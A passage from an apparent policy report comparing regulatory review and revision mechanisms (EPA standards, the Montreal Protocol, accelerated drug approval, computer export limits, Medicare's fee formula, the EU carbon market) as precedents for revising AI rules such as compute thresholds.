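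Meanwhile, the new limit has had little practical effect. States have to plan for cleaner air only after EPA designates the areas that fail the standard. In *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), a federal court in California found that EPA had missed its 7 February 2026 deadline without designating any areas. The court gave it until 6 February 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*, and on 2 October EPA notified states of the designations it intends to make. In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The 9-microgram limit was still in force in mid-November, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

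### Drinking water

A 1996 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act also requires EPA to review its drinking water rules at least every six years. These reviews have led to far fewer changes than the agency's air quality reviews.

In its first review of drinking water rules, finished in 2003, EPA examined 69 rules and judged one fit for revision, the rule on coliform bacteria, which can indicate sewage in the water. It issued the revised rule in 2013. In the second review, in 2010, it examined 71 rules and picked four to revise, covering two industrial solvents (trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene) and two chemicals used in water treatment (acrylamide and epichlorohydrin). In the third, in 2017, it examined 76 and picked eight, five on microbes such as *Legionella* and three on by-products of disinfection. In 2024, EPA completed a fourth review and picked no new rules. By then it had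 revised none of the rules picked in the second and third reviews.

The first three reviews covered 216 rules, counting a rule again each time EPA examined it. EPA judged 13 of them (6 per cent) fit for revision and had revised one by the time of the fourth review. McCray and colleagues included the drinking water reviews in their list of 32 initiatives but not among the five that qualified as planned adaptation.

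The count leaves out changes that EPA made by other routes. Lead and copper, for instance, were not among the 13 candidates, but EPA revised its rule on them in 2021 and 2024. The low rate also partly reflects how EPA sets the limits. An air quality standard depends on health alone, but EPA sets most drinking water limits as close to the health goal as is feasible, considering cost. If new research shows that a chemical is more dangerous than EPA thought, but laboratories can't reliably measure smaller amounts of it, the limit stays the same. The law also forbids revisions that would reduce health protection, so a review can't end in a looser limit.

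The most likely reason EPA left so many of its own candidates for revision unchanged is that it treats the review and the revision of drinking water rules as separate projects. The review ends in a list of rules that EPA intends to revise, with no fixed date for the revisions. An air quality review, by contrast, has a five-year deadline to produce a final rule that either changes the standard or keeps it. The AI clauses in California, New York and Illinois are more like the drinking water process, since the review ends in a recommendation and the legislature has no deadline for acting on it.

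### Toxic air pollutants

For more dangerous pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, Congress told EPA in 1990 to set standards industry by industry, based on what the cleanest existing plants achieve. EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of developments in "practices, processes, and control technologies". Once per industry, it must also check whether the remaining pollution poses too great a risk to health.

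The wording resembles Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, but this duty has a deadline that people living near the plants can enforce. In March 2017 a federal court in Washington ordered EPA to complete overdue reviews for about twenty industries, on a schedule that ran into 2020. EPA accepted that it was late and disputed only how much time it needed. The court's orders helped with those industries, but in 2022 EPA's inspector general reported that dozens of reviews were still overdue.

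Courts have also influenced what a review must cover. When EPA reviewed its standard for pulp mills, it looked only at the pollutants the standard already limited, although the mills emitted other listed toxins. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had to set limits for those as well. When a clause orders a review of an existing rule, the worst gap may be something the rule never covered. For example, an AI agency that reviewed only its compute threshold could overlook a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach it.

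Even a completed revision can be put on hold. EPA decided in 2020 that its standard for coal-fired power plants needed no change. It reconsidered under the next administration and tightened the standard in 2024. In 2025 President Trump used a Clean Air Act power to exempt dozens of plants from the tighter standard for two years.

### One evaluation with two answers

The mid-term evaluation of American vehicle standards is the clearest case of politics deciding a review. In 2012 EPA set limits on greenhouse gases from new cars and light trucks for model years 2017 to 2025. Because the cost of technology was uncertain that far ahead, EPA promised to decide by 1 April 2018 whether the limits for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate and, if they weren't, to start writing new ones.

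The clause met most of the design tests in earlier sections. It had a date, a responsible official, a list of factors to consider and a definite action for each possible finding. It also required new evidence, and in July 2016 EPA published a long technical report with the federal fuel-economy regulator and California's air quality board.

In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, EPA decided that the limits were appropriate. It found that carmakers could meet them mainly with improved petrol engines, at a cost similar to or lower than it had predicted in 2012. Carmakers objected that EPA had rushed the decision, which was not due for another fifteen months.

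President Trump's EPA withdrew that decision in April 2018, concluding that the limits were not appropriate and might be too strict. It cited low fuel prices, weak demand for electric cars and doubts about the earlier cost estimates. Some of the evidence was new, but most of it concerned the same questions about the same four model years.

The word "appropriate" gave the regulators latitude. The clause required them to consider factors such as cost, safety and emissions, but assigned no weights. An official who cared most about emissions and one who cared most about the price of a car could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions. A numerical test, such as a maximum cost per vehicle, would have left less room for disagreement, though officials could still have disputed the estimate.

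The reversal did not by itself change the limits. California and other states sued, but in 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the old limits were still in force. In 2020 EPA replaced them with a rule that required emissions to fall by about 1.5 per cent a year instead of about 5 per cent. It tightened the limits in 2021 under President Biden, and in February 2026 it repealed all its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles. Neither of these last two changes came from a scheduled review, and a government that strongly wants to change a rule usually doesn't need a revision clause to do it.

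This case is hard to count. The clause fired on time and a changed rule followed, so it counts as a success on both rates. But if EPA was right in January 2017, it was wrong in April 2018, and neither rate would reflect that error.

### The Montreal Protocol

The review clause in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best record of any in this section. The treaty's members must assess its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene beforehand. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

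The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. In 1990, after the first assessments, the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They tightened other controls in 1995, 1997 and 1999. In 2007 they moved developing countries' main deadline for phasing out HCFCs from 2040 to 2030. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do.

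The members could act quickly because the treaty has a short procedure, called an adjustment, for changing the controls on chemicals it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, and national parliaments don't need to ratify it.

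Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members agreed on an adjustment and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, took longer. Countries first proposed controls on them in 2009 and agreed on an amendment in 2016, which took effect in 2019. The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes between adding a high-risk use and adding a new area.

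EPA's air quality standards lack the Montreal Protocol's protection against reversal. One EPA Administrator makes the final decision, and the next can reopen it. Undoing an adjustment to the Protocol would take the same broad agreement among countries as making one, so a change of government in Washington can't do it. A short procedure and expert assessment can't fully explain the difference between the two systems, because EPA can also change a standard without going back to Congress and has had its own scientific committee throughout.

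Substitutes probably mattered most. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and both DuPont and its competitors expected to sell the replacements. The technology panel included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, and these engineers could tell the members which uses had a working alternative. As alternatives spread, a faster phase-out cost less, and fewer companies had a reason to oppose it.

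Methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers injected into soil, came under the same expert panels and adjustment procedure as the other chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005. But American growers of strawberries, tomatoes and other crops argued that they had no workable substitute for some uses. The members allowed exemptions, and in 2005 the United States could still use more than a third of its 1991 amount. The exemptions shrank over the following decade as growers found other methods.

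For AI rules, the closest thing to a substitute may be a cheaper way to comply, such as the automated safety test whose availability would set off O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger. A limit on a model's capabilities has no such substitute, because those capabilities are what the developer wants to sell.

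## Provisional approval of medicines and what follows it

When regulators approve a medicine provisionally, they specify the missing evidence in advance and require the company to produce it, whereas an air quality review considers whatever research has appeared since the last one. The drug goes on sale early because patients with a serious disease may not be able to wait for a full set of trials. The company runs the remaining trials while it sells the drug, and the regulator confirms or withdraws the approval after reviewing the results.

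The early evidence usually concerns a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. A trial can show within months that a drug shrinks tumours, for example, but may take years to show that patients live longer. Shrinking a tumour doesn't always lengthen life, so some of these drugs will turn out not to work.

### The American and European procedures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals up to June 2025. The agency's draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), describes the process:

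1. The company shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
2. FDA approves the drug and, by the same date, sets conditions for a confirmatory trial, such as a target completion date.
3. The company runs the trial and reports its progress about every six months.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, FDA lifts the requirement, which converts the drug to regular approval.
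5. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, FDA can start to withdraw the approval.

To withdraw a drug, the FDA centre that approved it normally consults outside advisers and then sends the company a proposal. The company can appeal in writing and meet the Commissioner, who heads the agency, or a stand-in who took no part in the proposal. The FDA must also take public comments and respond to them.

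Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial has failed but doesn't have to, so the drug stays on sale if the FDA does nothing.

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise it. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, it must meet a need that existing treatments don't, and the company must be likely to produce the missing data. The gain from having the drug early must also outweigh the risk of not having those data yet.

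Each authorisation lasts one year, and a company that doesn't apply for renewal loses it. If the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so a delay in the decision doesn't take the drug off the market.

This default is stricter than the American one, but it removed no drug for lack of evidence in its first ten years. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation* counts 30 authorisations up to June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, after a median of 4.2 years, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two, both pandemic flu vaccines, for commercial reasons. Opponents of an expiring law can block its renewal in Congress, but the Commission decides whether to renew a conditional authorisation, on the advice of the same committee that recommended the drug.

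Later cases show that the Commission can refuse a renewal, though not quickly. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (a muscle-wasting disease), was one of the 17 and had held a conditional authorisation since 2014. EMA's committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The Commission sent the question back to the committee in May 2024, after patients' families protested, and the authorisation ended in March 2025.

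European companies mostly submit the required data on time, but regulators can move the deadlines. By EMA's count, companies were more than a month late with only four of 57 completed obligations, but EMA had extended the deadlines for 17 of the 57. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019), which covers 26 medicines, reports changes to 27 of their 69 obligations.

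Some of the changes weakened the evidence. The maker of Diacomit, an epilepsy drug, had to compare it with a placebo in a randomised trial, but the group running the trial broke up and EMA accepted observational data instead. EMA also added obligations, as it did for the bowel cancer drug Vectibix when new data made the drug's benefit less certain.

In 16 of the 30 cases, conditional authorisation came up only after the company had applied. Provisional approval may therefore have been a compromise between approving a drug and refusing it, much as the ten-year limit helped the assault weapons ban pass Congress.

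### What became of the drugs

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to follow cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. It counted each approved use of a drug, known as an indication, separately. Of the 46 indications approved more than five years earlier, FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval, 10 (22 per cent) had lost their approval, and 7 (15 per cent) were still provisional after a median of 6.3 years.

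The firing rate is 85 per cent if late decisions count, compared with 38 per cent for the air quality standards. One likely reason is that a company with a successful drug wants the review to finish, because conversion to full approval ends the threat of withdrawal.

Conversion is weaker evidence of success than it sounds. Only 20 of the 46 indications had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, while 19 had not and seven were still being tested. If none of the ten withdrawn indications had shown a benefit, FDA must have converted nine others without one, which means that only about half of the indications that failed by this standard were withdrawn.

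The standard may be too strict. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined from the whole period, FDA based 19 on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Some patients would value a longer time without growth even if they lived no longer. The seven conversions based on tumour response and the one that followed a failed trial are harder to defend. Cliff points out in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research, that FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts a drug. After that, it is harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

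Newer cohorts give similar results. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) follows every cancer indication given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) covers 90 such indications from 2012 to 2020. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers 278 accelerated approvals across all diseases.

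| Approvals | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer indications, 2013–17 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| US cancer indications, 1992–2022 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| US cancer indications, 2012–20 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| US, all diseases, 1992–2021 | 278 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| EU, all diseases, 2006–16 | 30 | 37% | 7%, for commercial reasons | 57% |

These cohorts share many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Some have larger shares of open cases partly because their follow-up was shorter. The newer work also supports the doubts about conversion. In the 90-indication cohort, 27 indications had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and 33 were unknown.

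Drugs for diseases other than cancer seldom lose their accelerated approval. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 indications approved between 1992 and 2018, three-quarters of which FDA had converted to full approval. About 17 of the 86 confirmatory trials failed to meet requirements, though these may have involved fewer than 17 drugs because some drugs had several trials. Only one indication had lost its approval for lack of efficacy, more than 11 years after FDA granted it.

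Late trials are easier to count than drugs that don't work. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work, but a company whose drug may not work has a strong reason to let the trial run late.

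Some drugs still miss their deadlines for confirmation. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States were overdue, compared with 4 of 78 in China. China's scheme is younger, so fewer of its deadlines may have arrived. Delay can also be a warning about the drug itself, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that drugs with little clinical benefit took longer to reach full approval.

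### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011, mainly because of a trial in 463 women. About 36 per cent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on placebo. The FDA treated early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health and required a larger trial to check whether the drug improved that health.

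The larger trial was already recruiting when FDA approved Makena. But once American doctors could prescribe it, few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and about three-quarters of the participants lived abroad, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. The company announced the results in March 2019, eight years after the approval. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent of those on placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

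Makena stayed on the market for another four years. In October 2019 FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug. FDA's Commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a compilation by a software company.

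The company argued that the drug might still help Americans at high risk of premature birth, because the women in the second trial had a much lower risk than those in the first. This argument was available largely because the approval had pushed recruitment abroad, an example of how selling a product on provisional terms can undermine the trial meant to test it.

Makena's active ingredient was one of three drugs that raised concerns in the inspector general's review of 24 accelerated approvals, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers (Policy & Medicine, *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab*, 2025). Two have left the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

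### The 2022 reform

Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug, and must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and FDA must publish what they report. Congress also replaced the hearing with the written appeal and meeting described above. Makena went through the old procedure because the reform exempted withdrawals already in progress.

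FDA explained what "underway" means in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a draft in May 2026. According to Sava's (2025) summary, the trial needs a target completion date, enough progress to suggest that it will finish on time, and patients already enrolling. Richard Pazdur, then head of FDA's cancer centre, said that a drug without such a trial would not get accelerated approval even if it looked safe and effective (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*). Makena's trial had begun enrolling before the drug was approved, so meeting the enrolment requirement doesn't guarantee that a trial will finish early.

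Trials now start earlier. IntuitionLabs cites a study of cancer approvals in which the share with a trial underway at approval rose from 63 per cent in 1992–2013 to 85 per cent in 2014–2024. Between the same periods, the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 years to 2.3, and to withdrawal from 9.5 years to 3.2.

Little of this can be due to the reform. The FDA had already said in 2014 that it expected trials to be underway, or at least fully planned, by the time of approval. The inspector general found that half of all withdrawals up to 2022 had come since January 2021, and these all happened before Congress acted. The fall in waiting times is also partly an artefact, because a drug approved in 2020 can't have taken nine years to leave the market by 2024.

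A better test is Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma and the first that FDA withdrew under the new procedure. FDA approved it in February 2021, and its confirmatory trial then found more deaths than with the comparison drug. FDA took seven months, in 2023 and 2024, to move from a formal proposal to a final decision, compared with thirty for Makena. This is only one case, and evidence of extra deaths is harder to dispute than a lack of benefit.

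Even so, Pazdur called the withdrawal "arduous" and said such disputes keep reviewers from working on other companies' drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* also questions whether the expedited procedure is actually fast.

The reform left the word "may" in place, and recent cases suggest it still matters. In June 2026 a second confirmatory trial of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca also failed to show longer survival, and FDA had announced no withdrawal by August. Two muscular dystrophy drugs from Sarepta missed their main endpoint in November 2025, but the company said it would still discuss converting them to regular approval. By contrast, the maker of the cancer drug Tazverik pulled it from the market in March 2026, soon after a trial linked it to new blood cancers. In these few cases,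 failure to show a benefit led to negotiation rather than the quick withdrawal that followed signs of harm.

### Adaptive licensing

In 2012, Hans-Georg Eichler, then EMA's senior medical officer, proposed a more gradual form of approval in *Adaptive Licensing*, with co-authors including Kenneth Oye, who had also worked on the survey of planned adaptation in American agencies. They objected to treating approval as a single moment when a drug passes from experimental to fully accepted. Under their plan, a regulator would first license a drug for a small group of patients whose need justified the uncertainty, then collect data on those patients and widen or narrow the licence in planned steps.

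EMA tried the idea, under the name "adaptive pathways", in a pilot that began in March 2014. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, companies submitted 62 proposals, of which the agency judged most unsuitable and chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six then received formal joint advice from EMA and the bodies that assess whether drugs are worth paying for, and one received ordinary scientific advice.

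The drugs were still in early development when the pilot ended in 2016. The pilot therefore tested whether companies and regulators could agree on a plan, but not whether a regulator would narrow a licence if later evidence was unfavourable.

Critics attacked the plans for gathering evidence after approval. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments complained that neither EMA nor industry had worked out how to use "real world data", or data from everyday care (Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016)). Doctors choose who gets a drug in everyday care, so it is hard to separate the drug's effect from differences between patients. Three groups critical of the industry called the pilot a failure in a joint statement, Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016). They quoted EMA's own admission that most plans were vague about why companies would collect such data, and objected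 that EMA had kept the drugs and trial designs secret.

EMA answered that adaptive pathways was not a new route to approval. A drug's benefits would still have to outweigh its risks, only drugs for unmet needs would qualify, and the plan for collecting data would become legally binding once the drug was approved. EMA withheld the details because companies had shared commercially sensitive information at an early stage.

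The reply addresses the fear of lower standards at entry, but not the complaint about what happens after approval. A company can fully carry out a binding plan and still produce data too weak to justify narrowing a licence. Regulators can also replace a strong study with a weaker one after approval, as they did with Diacomit.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers also release products whose effects become clear only later, and users come to depend on them in the meantime. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days. A regulator that wanted to withdraw a model after two years of use would probably meet more resistance, including from businesses that had built products on the model.

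A compute threshold also resembles a surrogate endpoint, since it stands in for a danger that is harder to observe. Drug regulators order a study to find out whether the surrogate predicted the real outcome, but neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws require a study of whether models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations are more dangerous than models trained with less. An AI law could adopt a similar requirement by letting developers keep a lighter set of duties only if they produce specified evidence by a specified date.

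It would be harder to say what the evidence should show. Deaths and premature births are easy to define and count, but researchers still disagree about how to measure what an AI model can do. Trials are also poor at detecting rare disasters. If none of the 1,700 people in a trial the size of Makena's were harmed, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harm was below about 1 in 570. That rate might be acceptable for a drug's side effect, but not for the chance that a user succeeds in making a biological weapon, which would mostly hurt people who never used the model.

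A drug also stays the same after approval, so trial results from three years later still apply to what patients are taking, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or replace it within months. American cancer drugs took a median of 3.1 years to move from provisional to full approval. At that pace, the evidence on an AI model would often arrive after the model had gone out of use. An AI regulator would need faster studies, or would have to attach provisional approval to a developer or a class of models instead of a single product.

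Withdrawing an AI model may not be possible. When the FDA stops sales of a drug, the existing stock runs out or expires. But if a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with a copy can keep using the model indefinitely.

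## Numerical limits in export control, health spending and carbon markets

A numerical limit in law can become outdated just because the quantity it measures keeps growing, without new evidence like the trial results that prompt a drug regulator to reopen a decision. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the speed limit for computer exports, which the United States raised almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

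### Export limits on fast computers

American companies needed a licence to export any computer above a set speed, because officials worried that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the machine's specifications, so a real program might run much more slowly.

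No fixed limit on computer performance could have lasted. The export control limit in 1992 was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table shows the limits for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers faced a lower limit until late 2000.

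| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Level above which exporters had to notify the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before the tiers) | None |
| 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers) | None |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | None |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 |
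| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 |
| February 2006 | New unit (0.75 weighted teraflops) | The same, from April 2006 |

Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months.

Congress added the notification level, the only tightening in the table, after a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if any of several agencies objected within ten days. President Clinton had twice threatened a veto but signed the law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

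The law came with a revision clause, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50* still prints. The President could set a new notification level, but first had to send Congress a report that covered three things:

- how far other countries already sold computers of that speed;
- every significant military use for them;
- what those uses would mean for American national security.

The new level then took effect after 180 days, although the Clinton administration had wanted 30 to 60. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, had proposed the stricter controls.

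Reinsch was right about the number, since single chips from Motorola and AMD exceeded 2,000 MTOPS by October 1999. In July 2000 the Senate voted 86 to 11 to cut the wait to 60 days, which Senator Harry Reid called a big victory for the technology industry (HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000)). The change became law that October.

The waiting period did little to slow the rises. It applied to the notification level, while the President could raise the licence limit at once. The waits for two successive increases in the notification level also overlapped. Dates in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* show that the 28,000 level took effect on 26 February 2001, after the full 180 days, and lasted 22 days before 85,000 replaced it on 20 March.

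### The evidence behind each rise

GAO examined the government's reasons four times and found them inadequate each time.

The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study for this conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, when the study said computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control.

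The President's first report under the new law, in July 1999, left out the effect on national security and discussed the importance of a strong computer industry instead. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) pointed out that the new limits roughly matched the speeds of machines with four and eight Pentium processors that Intel's customers would be able to buy a year later.

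The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses identified in an earlier government-sponsored study. It also failed to mention that people could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, compared with the new limit of 28,000. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that, because of such clusters, controls on individual machines no longer worked.

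The rise to 190,000 began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report named ten companies and predicted that machines of this speed would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough, but gave GAO no documents to support this.

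These findings show that the limits were poorly justified, but the limits may still have been right. A limit of 7,000 MTOPS would have required licences for ordinary desktop computers by 2004. Some of the other companies expected to sell the faster machines from 2003, so the 2002 rise may have been only a year or two early. The State Department argued that clustering had already made the controls futile, but a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster didn't match a purpose-built machine.

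The larger problem was that the limit had stopped tracking danger. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 figure was based on the market and the government's ability to enforce a limit, not on military uses. Computers at or below that speed met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. An AI threshold that officials must keep in line with the "state of the art" could also stop tracking danger, since a dangerous model doesn't become safer when many companies can build one.

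The clause also had few exports left to control. The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. In 2001 it received 16 applications to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

This history fits what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. The law required a study before each change and GAO reported every failure, but only a new law from Congress within the waiting period could have stopped the President from going ahead.

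### Replacing the measure

By 2000, GAO, the computer industry and government experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer a good measure of computer performance. The figure depended mostly on a chip's clock rate and left out how fast data moved between processors and memory. It also included short, simple operations that home computers use for video and sound. Counting them overstated some machines' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced MTOPS.

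The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the total by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector computers and 0.3 for others. Vector computers apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially useful for weapons research. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion operations per second), which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 teraflops before weighting (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and other computers reached at 2.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

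Replacing the measure took much longer than raising the limit. The Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor basis for export control in 1995, but the replacement didn't take effect until April 2006. The 1997 law named MTOPS, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. The new measure then needed agreement from the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Even under the new measure, the limit had been raised several more times by the time the Federal Register published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

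Officials also forgot to update some of the numbers. A related rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a duty to notify Congress about sales to certain buyers in countries that supported terrorism. The main limit rose several times, but the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted when it removed the exemption in 2006 that this figure had been "repeatedly overlooked". By then no computer that slow was under national security controls. AI laws that copy a threshold from one another, or repeat it in several places, create the same risk.

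### Medicare's formula for doctors' fees

The President had to decide on each new export limit. Congress tried to avoid such decisions in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, which controlled Medicare's payments to doctors through a self-executing trigger called the sustainable growth rate.

Each year officials calculated a spending target that grew with doctors' costs, the number of patients, the economy and changes in the law. They compared all spending since 1996 with the target. If spending exceeded the target, the next year's fees fell or rose by less than doctors' costs. The adjustment could subtract at most 7 percentage points from the rise in costs, so if costs rose by 2 per cent, fees could ordinarily fall by at most about 5 per cent.

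The formula required a fee cut every year from 2002 to 2015. The first took effect and lowered fees by about 5 per cent. Congress cancelled the other 13, so only 7 per cent of the required cuts went through. The cancellations took 17 laws, five of them in 2010. Congress sometimes acted after the lower fees had legally begun and made the change retroactive.

Cancelling a cut made the next one larger, because Congress usually raised fees only for a limited time and left the formula in place. Suppose a formula requires a 5 per cent cut each year and Congress freezes fees for three years without changing the formula's running total. In the fourth year, fees must fall by 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, to catch up. The actual cut due reached 10 per cent in 2008 and more than 25 per cent in 2012. Cuts of that size might have led many doctors to turn away Medicare patients, so hardly anyone in Congress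 was willing to let one happen.

The formula also gave doctors no reason to change what they did. It based cuts on national spending, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests took the same cut as one who ordered more.

In April 2015, with a cut of 21 per cent due, Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. It was replaced by a system that began with small fixed increases. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $141 billion to deficits over about ten years, compared with letting the cuts take effect.

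The formula had more influence than the 7 per cent figure suggests. Congress generally froze fees or raised them by about 1 per cent, less than the growth in doctors' costs, and it usually paid for cancelling the cuts with savings elsewhere, many of them in health care. The threatened cut gave Congress a yearly deadline and a reason to find these savings. But Congress reached them through repeated bargaining, which the formula was meant to replace.

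### The carbon market's reserve

The European Union's carbon market has a self-executing trigger with a much better record. Power stations, factories and airlines need one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments auction many of the allowances. After the 2008 recession, companies emitted less than expected, and by 2013 they held about 2 billion spare allowances. The price of an allowance fell below €5, too low to encourage much investment in cleaner equipment.

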